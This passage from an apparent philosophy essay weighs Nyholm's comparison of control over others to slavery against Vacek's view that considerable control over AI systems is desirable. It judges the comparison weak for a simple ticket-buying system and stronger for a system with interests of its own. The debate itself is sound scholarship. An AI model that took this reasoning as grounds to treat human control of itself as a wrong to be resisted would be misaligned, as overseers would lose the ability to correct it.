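It would also be less obvious that they *should* direct it. Chin and colleagues cite Nyholm's view that control over oneself is usually good, while control over others can amount to slavery, and Vacek's reply that limited but considerable control over AI systems is desirable. Nyholm's comparison is weak for a system that only buys cinema tickets, since changing its price limit doesn't wrong it. The comparison would be much stronger if the system had interests of its own and its end goals reflected them.
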